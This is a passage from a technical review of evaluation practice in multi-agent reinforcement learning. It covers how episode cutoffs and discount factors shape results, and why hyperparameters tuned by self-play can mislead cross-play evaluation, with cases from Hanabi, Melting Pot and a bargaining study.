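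*Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports clear improvements from the same correction on two other simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, and notes that papers often do not document how they handle time limits. In Atari games with several lives, an episode can end when the player loses a life or only when the game is over. According to *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, two widely used libraries end the episode at each lost life by default and two others do not, and DQN's scores can differ greatly between the two options. Two researchers could therefore run the same algorithm with the same listed hyperparameters and still train on different tasks.

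### Three cutoffs on Mountain Car

Patterson and colleagues measured how the episode cutoff affects results on Mountain Car, the hill-climbing task from the resampling study. The agent loses a point on every step until the car reaches the top. They ran EQRC, an algorithm that uses a neural network, with cutoffs of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. With shorter cutoffs, the average looked better and the runs differed less.

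Part of this is arithmetic. Suppose an agent reaches the top in 150 steps in 90% of episodes and gets stuck forever in the other 10%. Its average return is −155 with a cutoff of 200, −185 with 500 and −1,135 with 10,000. The agent behaves identically in all three cases, but a short cutoff makes its failures lower the average much less. The cutoff also changes how hard the task is, because it returns a stuck agent to the start, where it gets another chance to explore.

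The original version of the task had no early cutoff, and agents took a few thousand steps on average to finish their first episode. OpenAI Gym, a popular collection of environments, later introduced the limit of 200 steps. Patterson and colleagues regard this change as an example of researchers making a problem easier to suit their algorithms. They recommend a cutoff that is large but shorter than the whole run, so that one unlucky episode can't use up all the training. A search that included the cutoff as a hyperparameter and kept the setting with the best average return would always pick 200.

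### How the discount factor and the episode length interact

The share of the total weight that lies beyond step T is γᵀ, which makes it easy to check whether a discount factor and an episode length fit together:

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Weight beyond step 20 | Weight beyond step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 0.96 | 25 | 44% | 1.7% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 82% | 37% |
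| 0.995 | 200 | 90% | 61% |

With γ = 0.96 and episodes of 20 steps, 44% of the discount weight in an endless task falls after the reset. If the program treats the reset as a true ending, a steady reward of 1 per step is worth 14 at the start of an episode instead of 25. If the program counts value beyond the reset, nearly half of what the agent is trying to maximize comes from steps that a 20-step evaluation doesn't score. Either choice can be correct, depending on whether the task ends at step 20. At γ = 0.90 only 12% of the weight falls after the reset, so a low discount factor can look better in a search just because mishandling the time limit affects it less.

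Some researchers use a formula to set the discount factor from the episode length. *XQCfD* (2026) uses γ = 1 − 5/T, where T is the episode length, and keeps the result between 0.95 and 0.995. Between those limits, the effective horizon is a fifth of the episode, or 100 steps in an episode of 500. For episodes shorter than 100 steps, the lower limit applies and the effective horizon stays at 20 steps, which is the whole of a 20-step episode. A rule like this avoids a search over γ and is easy to report, but it doesn't determine what the score should measure.

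### The discount threshold for cooperation

When two learners play a repeated game, the discount factor and the episode length also determine which pairs of strategies are equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example, each player cooperates or defects. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In a single round, defecting is better whatever the other player does.

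Suppose the game goes on forever and both players use the grim-trigger strategy: cooperate until someone defects, then defect for good. A player who keeps cooperating earns 3/(1 − γ). A player who defects now earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good if

3 ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ, or γ ≥ 0.5.

In general, the threshold is the gain from defecting once (5 − 3) divided by the difference between the lone defector's payoff and the mutual defection payoff (5 − 1). Schaefer (2022) derives the same condition with rescaled payoffs in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

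Cooperation is risky even when it is an equilibrium, since the other player may defect from the start. A player who meets such an opponent loses 1 point by cooperating in the first round. The last column of the table gives the smallest probability of facing a grim-trigger player at which starting with cooperation is still worthwhile.

| Discount factor | Cooperate throughout | Defect now | Probability needed |
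|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 5.0 | 5.7 | never pays |
| 0.50 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 100% |
| 0.60 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 30 | 14 | 6% |
| 0.96 | 75 | 29 | 2% |

Raising γ from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore makes it possible for grim trigger to sustain cooperation. If γ is part of the players' goals, an experimenter who tunes it for high joint payoffs is choosing a game in which cooperation is easier to sustain. If γ is only an aid to training, the equilibrium analysis should use the discount factor of the real task.

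Episode length has an even sharper effect. If both players know that the game lasts exactly 20 rounds, a defection in round 20 can't be punished, so both defect. Their choices in round 19 then can't affect round 20, so they defect in round 19 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome for any known length, even with γ = 1. A random ending avoids this, because a chance of stopping works like discounting. Schaefer notes that laboratory experiments imitate a discount factor of 0.75 by ending the game with probability 0.25 after each round. If the players also discount, the effective discount factor is γ times the probability of another round. With γ = 0.6 and an 80% chance of another round, it is 0.48, just below the threshold.

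Learning programs need more than the threshold. Schaefer simulated pairs of Q-learners that remembered only the previous round, in 150,000 combinations of payoffs, discount factor, learning rate and exploration rate (the probability of a random action). Each combination got 100 games of a million rounds. Although γ was above the threshold in every combination, many pairs never learned to cooperate. Schaefer compares the strength of the pull towards cooperation with that of the pull towards defection, using a model from evolutionary game theory. Cooperation began to appear when the ratio of the two reached about

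γ/(1 − γ) × K × ε,

where ε is the exploration rate and K is a number, fitted to the simulations, that depends on the learning rate. In the same game, a pair of agents may thus cooperate at one learning rate and defect at another. The formula describes these simulations well but has no proof behind it, and it counts only forgiving strategies as cooperative, so grim trigger itself doesn't qualify.

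### Isolated regions of cooperation

Barnett and Burden (2022), in *Oases of Cooperation*, looked for cooperation in DQN and PPO agents with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. They trained pairs of agents over a grid of learning rates and discount factors, for 100,000 rounds with DQN and 400,000 with PPO. They measured how often each agent cooperated and how often it chose the same action as tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. They checked this in actual play and on randomly generated histories. The random histories are necessary because two agents that always defect also copy each other perfectly in actual play.

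In games of exactly 100 rounds, the DQN agents learned to defect almost everywhere on the grid, and the PPO agents defected most of the time. Theory predicts this, since the agents saw the full history and could count the rounds. Barnett and Burden then let each game end at a random point between round 1 and round 100, which didn't help. The cap of 100 rounds undermines their view that cooperation is a possible equilibrium in this version. Players who can count know that nothing follows round 100, so backward induction from that round again leads to defection.

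When both agents started untrained, they cooperated only if they saw less of the past and could no longer count the rounds. PPO agents that saw only the previous round cooperated at a learning rate of 0.000001 and a discount factor of 0.9. At ten times that learning rate and the same discount factor, one agent learned tit-for-tat and the other learned to defect, so the pair mostly defected. DQN agents that saw five rounds cooperated moderately around a learning rate of 0.00005 and a discount factor of 0.8. Most other settings led to defection, as did DQN with one round of memory and PPO with five. These discount factors are all well above the threshold of 0.5, so the threshold can't explain why one setting led to cooperation and a nearby one didn't. The two cooperative learning rates differ by a factor of 50, though the pairs also had different memories and discount factors.

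Training against a fixed opponent produced similar jumps. Barnett and Burden used an opponent that plays tit-for-tat until a random round and then always defects. The best agents chose the same action as tit-for-tat 80% to 85% of the time. PPO did best with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a discount factor of 0.96. At the neighboring setting, 0.0003 and 0.95, the agent's choices were unrelated to tit-for-tat's.

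Training against this opponent can also prepare agents to cooperate with each other. Two PPO agents that did this at the best setting and then trained together cooperated in about 90% of the randomly generated histories, although they no longer resembled tit-for-tat. DQN agents with the same preparation still defected more often than they cooperated.

Barnett and Burden warn that a small change in settings could turn a cooperative system into an uncooperative one. Their maps may exaggerate how jagged the boundary is, but readers can't check because the paper reports neither the number of seeds per setting nor the spread between runs. If every setting had a 5% chance of producing a cooperative pair, a grid of 50 settings trained once each would typically show two or three isolated cooperative settings, in different places each time. Repeating the cooperative settings and their neighbors on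 new seeds would show whether they produce cooperation reliably or did so by chance. Barnett and Burden also tested jointly trained agents only with their training partners, so it is unknown whether an agent from one of these settings would cooperate with an agent from another run.

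## Cross-play experiments: when the best setting for self-play is the wrong one

An experimenter who selects settings by self-play score can misjudge in two ways how well the agents will play with partners from other runs.

One reason for the gap between self-play and cross-play scores is noise. When we choose the setting with the highest self-play score, that score is too high on average, because selection favors settings that got lucky (maximization bias). The same agents' cross-play score is inflated less or not at all, so the gap looks wider than it is. Retraining the chosen setting with new seeds and measuring both scores again removes this bias.

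The other problem is a mismatch between self-play and cross-play. A setting may score highest in self-play because it lets each pair settle on an arbitrary convention that agents from other runs don't share. New seeds don't help, because each new pair settles on its own convention and again scores well in self-play.

Forkel and Foerster (2025), in *Entropy is all you need for Inter-Seed Cross-Play in Hanabi*, show the mismatch with a one-round game. Two players each choose one of three actions, and both receive the payoff in the table:

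| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play A | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Play B | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Play C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Agents that train together can score 2 by both playing A or both playing B. If half the runs settle on A and half on B, agents from different runs clash half the time, scoring −2, and so average 0. An agent that always plays C scores 1 with anyone.

Suppose one setting produces pairs that play A or B, and a second produces pairs that play C. Selection by self-play picks the first setting, which scores 2, over the second, which scores 1. The scores contain no noise, so the two-stage procedure would confirm this choice every time. When agents play with partners they did not train with, the first setting scores 0 and the second scores 1.

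### Why randomness in training can help with strangers

The entropy coefficient partly determines which kind of pair a run produces. If the partner plays A with probability p and B with probability q, playing A beats playing C only when p is more than three times q. With a weak entropy bonus, a small early imbalance between A and B can grow past that ratio. A strong bonus keeps p and q close together, so C remains better and every run learns to prefer it. After training, the agents always take their most probable action, which recovers most of the reward they lost to random actions during training.

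A later version of the paper proves part of this. The theorem covers agents that store separate probabilities for every situation and follow the exact gradient. Above some finite entropy coefficient, such agents reach the same policy from any starting point, and that policy treats interchangeable actions alike. The theorem does not cover neural networks or the noisy gradient estimates of real training. An earlier version claimed to cover noisy estimates, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in the proof and withdrew that part.

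Agents that agree may still agree on a poor policy. Suppose two agents get a reward of 3 if both choose A or both choose B, 2 if both choose C, and 0 otherwise. With a strong entropy bonus, they learn to rate A and B equally and C lower. They then choose between A and B at random and get 1.5 on average, although always choosing C would give them 2.

In another of the paper's examples, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can send a signal, "on" or "off", without losing points, but pairs from different runs may give the signals opposite meanings. She can also give up points to show Bob the animal, or end the game and gain 1 point. When showing the animal takes away 3 points, a high enough entropy coefficient leads every run to do it, for a score of 7. When it takes away 8, showing the animal would still score 2, but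 no coefficient leads to it. With low coefficients, pairs rely on signals that only partners from the same run are sure to understand. With high ones, Bob guesses too randomly during training to make up for the 8 lost points, so Alice ends the game.

### The reversal in Hanabi

Forkel and Foerster then tested plain PPO on Hanabi. They trained four seeds at each of ten entropy coefficients from 0.01, the usual value, to 0.10. In the two-player game, 0.05 gave the best cross-play score. To avoid selection bias, they trained four new seeds at 0.05 for the final comparison.

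Their main rival was off-belief learning, a specialized algorithm that discourages agents from reading private conventions into a partner's moves. They wrote their own version of it. They also ran PPO with a second network design, which processes public and private information separately:

| Method | 2 players, self-play | 2 players, cross-play | 3 players, self-play | 3 players, cross-play | 4 players, self-play | 4 players, cross-play |
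|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| PPO, 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 | 24.48 | 24.28 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| PPO, 0.05, second network | 24.49 | 24.46 | 24.66 | 24.55 | 24.55 | 24.30 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.35 | 24.30 | 24.48 | 24.47 | not run | not run |

With two players, a researcher who tunes PPO by self-play score picks 0.01, because 24.51 is higher than 24.48. PPO then scores 15.45 in cross-play and loses to off-belief learning by almost 9 points. A researcher who tunes by cross-play score picks 0.05, and PPO wins by 0.15 points. The two would publish opposite conclusions about whether coordination with strangers needs a specialized algorithm.

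Noise is far too small to explain the gap. The self-play averages have standard errors of about 0.02, so picking the best of ten equally good settings would inflate the winner's score by only 0.03 points. Self-play also hardly distinguishes the two settings in the two-player game. Their scores differ by 0.03, which is about one standard error of that difference, so a repeat of the experiment could easily have favored 0.05.

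With three players, the setting 0.01 beats 0.05 in self-play by 0.28 points, or about ten standard errors. Selecting by self-play would therefore nearly always pick 0.01 and lose 20.7 points in cross-play. More tuning seeds would only make this wrong choice more certain. With five players, 0.01 scored 24.09 in self-play and 0.32 in cross-play, while 0.08 scored 23.32 in self-play and 21.27 in cross-play.

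PPO's win over off-belief learning is less secure with three players, because it depends on the second network design. PPO with the ordinary design scored 24.28, below off-belief learning's 24.47. The original paper on off-belief learning reported 23.02 in three-player cross-play, 1.45 points less than the new version. That older score would have been a weak baseline for PPO, just as PPO at 0.01 was a weak baseline for the specialized algorithms.

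Earlier results from Hu and colleagues show a similar reversal between algorithms. They added other-play to the SAD method. Other-play relabels the card colors at random during training so that agents can't build conventions on them. The self-play score fell by only 0.04 points, while the cross-play score rose from 2.52 to 15.32. They also tried an extra training task, in which agents predict whether a card is playable. SAD with this task but without other-play had the best self-play score, 24.09, and scored 17.65 in cross-play. Adding other-play to this version changed the self-play score to 24.06 and the cross-play score to 22.07.

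### A second reversal, and an unexplained difference

Like the entropy coefficient, the PPO setting λ can affect cross-play scores. PPO estimates how good an action was by mixing observed rewards with the predictions of a second network, and λ controls the mix. At 0 the estimate relies mostly on predictions, and at 1 on observed rewards. With the entropy coefficient at 0.05, λ = 0.8 scored 24.51 in self-play and 16.18 in cross-play, while λ = 0.9 scored 24.47 in self-play and 24.48 in cross-play. The suggested reason is that errors in the predictions can push a pair towards one of two equivalent conventions.

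The cross-play score is a safer guide for choosing settings than the self-play score or the gap between the two. Of the 18 combinations of entropy coefficient and λ, the one with the highest self-play score scores 16.18 in cross-play. Choosing the combination with the smallest gap would be no better, because an entropy coefficient of 0.10 with λ = 1 has no gap, but its agents score only 10.07 with any partner.

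The two experiments gave different results for the same setting, an entropy coefficient of 0.01 with λ = 0.9, although both used the same type of network and four seeds. The first gave 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play, and the second gave 24.18 and 22.78. The self-play scores differ by more than the spread between seeds would suggest, so some unlisted detail may have changed. In the second experiment, self-play selection at λ = 0.9 would have picked 0.05, the right choice. The two-player loss of 9 points is therefore an uncertain estimate. The losses with three or more players are much larger, so they are better evidence for the reversal.

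Forkel and Foerster also varied the entropy coefficient in two other cooperative games. In Overcooked, a kitchen game, stronger entropy bonuses closed the gap between self-play and cross-play scores, and in some layouts cross-play scores were still improving at a coefficient of 0.50, fifty times the usual Hanabi value. In Yokai, a card game about keeping track of what others know, the gap closed only when the bonus was so strong that the agents could hardly learn. Experimenters should therefore measure cross-play in each new game instead of copying 0.05 from Hanabi.

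Measuring cross-play adds little computing time to a search that already uses several seeds. A two-player Hanabi training run took more than 40 hours on a graphics processor, so the forty runs for ten coefficients took at least 1,600 hours. Playing 5,000 games between two trained agents took about a quarter of a second.

### Error bars for a matrix of pairings

Four runs of a two-player game give twelve off-diagonal cells, but there are still only four independent runs. One bad run lowers every cell in its row and column.

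Hu and colleagues report cross-play averages with and without the worst of their twelve agents. For SAD with the extra training task, the average is 17.65 with that agent and 21.09 without it, so one bad run out of twelve lowered the average by 3.4 points. Each agent appears in 22 of the 132 off-diagonal cells, so the worst one must have averaged about 0.5 points in its cells.

The usual standard error treats the cells as independent. It divides their standard deviation by the square root of the number of cells. To see how wrong this can be, suppose that each run i adds its own amount aᵢ to the score of every pairing it joins, so that runs i and j together score

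μ + aᵢ + aⱼ,

and let τ be the standard deviation of these amounts. In the average over all pairings of m runs, each aᵢ has weight 2/m, so the true standard error is 2τ/√m. With four runs this is τ, while the usual formula gives about 0.30τ. With ten runs the true value is 0.63τ and the usual formula gives about 0.13τ.

If scores depend only on whether two conventions match, as in the lever game, the pairings behave almost as if they were independent. Even then, the usual formula counts run 1 paired with run 2 and run 2 paired with run 1 as separate evidence, although their scores may be nearly identical.

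Forkel and Foerster propose using each run in only one team. To get m independent cross-play scores in an n-player game, the experimenter trains m × n runs, divides them into m teams, and averages each team's score over the possible seatings. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the m team scores divided by √m. Eight runs of a two-player game give four scores. If these are 24, 23, 10 and 23, the average is 20 and the standard error is 3.3. A 95% interval extends 10.6 points to either side, so eight runs give only a rough estimate of the average when one pairing in four fails.

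The average over the full matrix is still unbiased and at least as precise as the average over separate teams. An experimenter can therefore report the full average with the standard error from separate teams, which is a conservative estimate of the full average's uncertainty.

The Hanabi comparison with off-belief learning still used the usual formula, partly to match earlier papers and partly to limit computation. With the reported standard errors of 0.02, PPO's two-player lead of 0.15 is about five standard errors of the difference. If the true errors are three times as large, as they could be with four runs, the lead is less than two. The drop from about 24 points to below 4 in the three-player game would still be clear with these larger errors.

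### Different implementations of one algorithm

Cross-play between seeds tests agents that share all their code. Independently developed agents would come from developers who read the same description of an algorithm and wrote their own programs. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) simulated such developers by writing 22 versions of PPO with other-play for the game Yokai and training each with eight seeds, for 176 runs in all. The versions differed in network design, entropy coefficient, λ, discount factor, learning-rate schedule and similar details.

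Wolski and colleagues then dropped the eleven versions whose average self-play score was below 5 and paired agents from the rest. Agents from different seeds of the same version scored 4.89 on average, with a 95% interval from 4.61 to 5.17. Agents from different versions scored 4.85, with an interval from 4.75 to 4.94. The researchers conclude that cross-play between seeds is a reasonable substitute for cross-play between implementations, at least for other-play.

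The data rule out a large penalty for meeting another version. If the two averages were independent, the 95% interval for their difference would run from about −0.25 to 0.33, which is compatible with a loss of up to 7%. The published interval for different versions may also be too narrow, because it is about as narrow as one would expect from 440 independent pairings. Each agent meets one agent from each of the ten other versions, so it appears in ten pairings, and the 88 remaining runs can form at most 44 pairings that share no run.

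Three of the eight seeds in one version were clearly weaker than the others. At least one weak seed appears in 64% of the pairings when every seed plays every other, and in 64% on average when the eight seeds form four random pairs. Separate pairs therefore don't reduce the expected influence of weak runs, although Wolski and colleagues warn that weak seeds would take part in a disproportionate number of pairings if everyone played everyone. Separate pairs do give more accurate error bars.

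The self-play filter limits the conclusion further. It is partly realistic, because developers would not release an agent that fails with its own partner. But it removed half the versions, so small details clearly affected how well the agents learned. The study shows only that the successful versions were compatible with each other. The filter and the final comparison also used the same runs, so a version near the cutoff may have passed because its seeds were lucky.

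Settings could still affect cross-play even though 4.89 and 4.85 are close, because if one version's agents lost a point with every partner, both averages would fall by about the same amount. Other-play itself may explain much of the compatibility, since it trains agents not to rely on arbitrary labels. The findings are therefore consistent with the Hanabi results for plain PPO, where one setting changed cross-play by many points. Wolski and colleagues tested one game and one training algorithm, and every version came from the same team.

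Results from separate laboratories are less reassuring. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, also added other-play to SAD on Hanabi, with ten seeds. Their cross-play score fell from 14.12 to 11.35, whereas Hu and colleagues had seen it rise by almost 13 points. Other-play also lowered the scores of the two other algorithms they tried. The two laboratories' methods differed in more than small details. For example, Hu and colleagues mixed four network designs, and the lengths of training may not match. But independent developers would differ in such ways too, and here the differences reversed the measured effect of other-play.

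Yu and colleagues also measured mismatch directly, by recording the situations that arose when an agent played with a new partner and counting how often its training partner would have made the same move as the new one. Across 900 pairings of 30 agents from three algorithms, this share was strongly correlated with the score, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.91. A pair of seeds can therefore do well together because their conventions happen to be similar, and their score is then weak evidence of how either would do with a less similar partner.

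### Keeping some partners for the final test

When an experimenter selects settings by cross-play score, the partners have been used for tuning and the winning score has a maximization bias. This bias can be larger than in self-play, because cross-play scores often vary more. Scoring the selected setting again with new seeds of the same algorithm corrects the bias, as in the Hanabi experiment, but doesn't show how the agents would do with partners of a different kind.

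Some researchers therefore add partners trained with other algorithms. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) pairs its agents with 40 agents from four self-play methods, but warns that these cannot represent every possible unfamiliar partner. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports separate scores for self-play, cross-play between seeds, and cross-play with agents from other methods. It also tests its agents with people.

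Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games, tests agents with held-out partners. According to *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), researchers may train as much as they like in each game's physical world, but not in the test scenarios, which add unfamiliar agents to that world.

Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, describe a 2023 competition built on this rule. It used four games in which the players' interests partly conflict, and it had three phases:

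1. During development, teams could study 22 public scenarios and the agents in them, and submit entries twice a day.
2. In a ten-day practice phase, they received scores on 12 hidden scenarios and could adjust their entries in response.
3. For the final ranking, each team chose up to three of its existing entries. The organizers ran these on all 51 hidden scenarios, which included the 12 from the practice phase, and counted each team's best score.

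Almost a quarter of the final scenarios had thus already guided the teams' choices. Counting the best of three entries also adds maximization bias, up to 0.85 standard errors if the entries are equally good and their errors are independent. In a cleaner design, each team would choose one entry after the practice phase, and the organizers would score it only on the other 39 scenarios. The new partners were also fairly similar to the old ones. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* notes that the hidden scenarios came from the same distribution as the public ones, and the organizers later concluded that the two sets were more alike than they had expected.

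The winning entry used fixed rules instead of learning. Its designers wrote rules for each game and refined them by watching the scores. In a game about claiming territory, the agents began with a set sequence of moves and treated any neighbor that did not perform it as an outsider. In another, about cleaning a shared river, they lined up along a wall and divided the work at step 35. Cross-play should expose private conventions like these, but they worked because many scenarios placed several copies of an entry among unfamiliar agents, and the contest scored only the entry's own agents. Trivedi and colleagues found that entries with high scores often left the other agents badly off. In one case, two copies of an entry removed the only outsider and shared its territory.

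Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalyzed the results using labels for the kinds of cooperation each scenario required, such as reciprocity or following a convention. They estimated how well each entry did when a scenario required a given ability and when it did not. The top entries stood out mainly in scenarios that required none of the labeled abilities, and some lower-ranked entries did better at reciprocity and at following conventions. Tešić and colleagues think the leaders plausibly gained much of their advantage from scenarios that did not reward cooperation. The evidence is tentative because some abilities were needed in only a few scenarios and the analysis kept only labels associated with lower scores.

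The organizers proposed ranking entries game by game, varying the scenarios more, and using several measures of welfare, including the effect on the other agents. A successor contest in 2024 switched to agents built on language models and kept the development phase separate from a test with unfamiliar partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports that some entries were moderately successful at negotiation, but they struggled when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm.

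## A case in detail: a 2021 bargaining study that selected settings by self-play welfare

In a bargaining problem, both players gain from an agreement but prefer different ones, unlike in Hanabi, where both want the same score and only need compatible ways of reaching it. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, tested how separately trained agents handle bargaining problems. They conclude that algorithms known for learning to cooperate often fail to do so when two developers aimed for different kinds of agreement. They report in an appendix that they selected hyperparameters by self-play results, so readers can work out which findings might depend on that choice.

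### Two good agreements

The smallest game in the study is a version of Bach or Stravinsky. Two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Player 2 picks Bach | Player 2 picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 picks Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria. Both are also Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off. Welfare functions rank them differently:

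- Utilitarian welfare is the sum of the payoffs. It favors Bach, by 5 to 4.
- Egalitarian welfare is the lower of the two payoffs. It favors Stravinsky, by 2 to 1.
- Nash welfare is the product of the payoffs. It is 4 for both, but 4.5 if the players toss a fair coin that both can see, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average.
- Inequity-averse welfare is the sum minus β times the gap between the players' recent rewards. If the gap covered only one round, Bach would be worth 5 − 3β and Stravinsky 4, so Stravinsky would win for any β above 1/3.

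If the game were symmetric, with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), a coin toss between the two outcomes would give each player 2.5 on average, and it would be optimal under every welfare function that treats the players alike. The asymmetric game has no such obvious compromise, so two reasonable developers may train for different welfare functions. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

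### Games and algorithms

The study compares two bargaining games with two social dilemmas, in which there is only one obvious way to cooperate. The dilemmas are the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid, and each player earns 1 point for picking up any coin but loses 2 points when the other player picks up a coin of that player's own color.

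The bargaining games are repeated Bach or Stravinsky, with the payoffs above, and an asymmetric Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players can collect a Cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, and it benefits one of them more. Each Disagreement coin has a color, and only the player of that color can take it. Always collecting the Cooperation coin gives the highest total payoff, but it is fairer if the disadvantaged player sometimes takes a Disagreement coin.

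Stastny and colleagues used two learning algorithms. An ordinary learner treats the other player as fixed. LOLA, introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), assumes that the other player is about to take a learning step of size η, and improves the agent's return after that step. Player 1's weights θ₁ change by

δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where V₁ and V₂ are the players' returns, δ is player 1's own learning rate, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients with respect to each player's weights. The second term measures how player 1 can steer the other player's learning to its own benefit. With η = 0 it vanishes and LOLA becomes an ordinary learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, according to *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), LOLA agents learn to play tit-for-tat. LOLA has no welfare function to maximize, so the seed and the settings determine which agreement a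 run reaches.

The other algorithm, amTFT (approximate Markov tit-for-tat), comes from *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017). It trains a pair of cooperative policies to maximize the total payoff, and a separate policy for punishment. During play, an agent compares its partner's actions with what the cooperative policy would have done, and punishes the partner for a while if it detects defection. Stastny and colleagues let the cooperative policies maximize any chosen welfare function, and trained utilitarian and inequity-averse versions. They also made the punishment harsher by having the agent minimize its partner's reward, rather than just act selfishly as it does in the original.

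### The score and the selection rule

Because no single welfare function is the right one, the study scores a pair of agents by whichever welfare function rates it highest:

score = max over w of [w(pair) − w(failure)] / [w(best) − w(failure)].

Here w(failure) is the welfare when cooperation fails, and w(best) is the highest possible welfare. In Bach or Stravinsky, a pair scores 1 under the utilitarian function if it always agrees on Bach, 1 under the inequity-averse function if it always agrees on Stravinsky, and 0 if it never matches.

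Stastny and colleagues tuned by hand and by grid search, and kept the settings with "the most welfare-optimal results when evaluating in self-play", meaning those closest to the best outcome under each welfare function. They list these main settings:

| Games and algorithm | Learning rate | Episodes | Episode length | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix games, LOLA with exact gradients | 1.0 | not applicable | not applicable | 0.96 |
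| Matrix games, amTFT | 0.03 | 800 | 20 | 0.96 |
| Coin Game, LOLA with sampled gradients | 0.05 | 2,048,000 | 40 | 0.90 |
| Asymmetric Coin Game, LOLA with sampled gradients | 0.1 | 2,048,000 | 40 | 0.90 |
| Both Coin Games, amTFT | 0.1 | 4,000 | 100 | 0.96 |

The matrix games are the prisoner's dilemma and Bach or Stravinsky. In the same Coin Game, LOLA trained with a discount factor of 0.90 and 40-step episodes, while amTFT used 0.96 and 100 steps. Each combination is reasonable on its own, since less than 2% of the discount weight falls after the end of the episode. But the effective horizon is 10 steps for LOLA and 25 for amTFT, so the two algorithms were not optimizing quite the same objective.

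Episode length also changed between versions of the work. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a March 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, used 100-step episodes for amTFT in the matrix games, where the later paper used 20. *Towards cooperation in learning games*, an earlier draft by Clifton and Riché from the same group, used 20 steps in both the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. The later paper does not explain these choices.

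The paper also doesn't state the number of runs behind each average, the grids, the number of tuning seeds, how many settings the researchers tried by hand, or whether the reported runs were new or came from the search. The table omits η, which controls how strongly LOLA tries to steer its partner, and β, which defines the inequity-averse goal. The paper refers readers to parameter files stored with each run in its code. The March draft used 40 training runs, and Clifton and Riché used ten, but we can't infer from either number how many the final paper used.

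Stastny and colleagues report two kinds of discarded run, without counting them:

- In Bach or Stravinsky, some amTFT runs trained for utilitarian welfare settled on Stravinsky instead of Bach.
- In the asymmetric Coin Game, some LOLA runs produced two agents that never became competent at picking up any coin.

### What happened in cross-play

The final paper shows its Bach or Stravinsky results as graphs, but the March draft gives average payoffs:

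| Algorithm and pairing | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, self-play | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, cross-play | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| amTFT, both utilitarian, self-play | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| amTFT, both utilitarian, cross-play | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| amTFT, both inequity-averse, self-play | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| amTFT, both inequity-averse, cross-play | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| amTFT, one of each, cross-play | 0.00 | 0.00 |

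Agents trained with amTFT for the same welfare function lost almost none of their payoff in cross-play. Those trained for different welfare functions lost all of it, because one kept choosing Bach and the other Stravinsky. LOLA agents lost half, because some runs had settled on Bach, some on Stravinsky and some on alternating between them.

The final paper reports normalized cross-play scores for amTFT in the asymmetric Coin Game. It includes a third kind of agent that accepts both welfare functions. This agent starts with one and picks again at random when its partner seems to be following the other.

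| Player 1 accepts | Player 2: utilitarian | Player 2: inequity-averse | Player 2: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The original table does not show which player each axis stands for. The rows are probably player 1 and the columns player 2, because player 1's policy always comes first in the paper and a similar table in the March draft is arranged that way.

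The score depends heavily on which player has which welfare function. A utilitarian player 1 and an inequity-averse player 2 score 0.12, but if they swap welfare functions they score 0.92. The rules of the game may explain why. Suppose player 1 gains more from the Cooperation coin, as it does from Bach. An inequity-averse player 2 then sometimes takes a Disagreement coin to even things out, and a utilitarian player 1 punishes this as defection. In the reverse pairing, player 2 never takes a Disagreement coin, although player 1 would have allowed it, so there is little to punish. Agents with different welfare functions therefore clash badly only when each insists on the arrangement that suits it better. Averaged over both orders, pairs with different welfare functions score 0.52 and pairs with the same one score 0.89.

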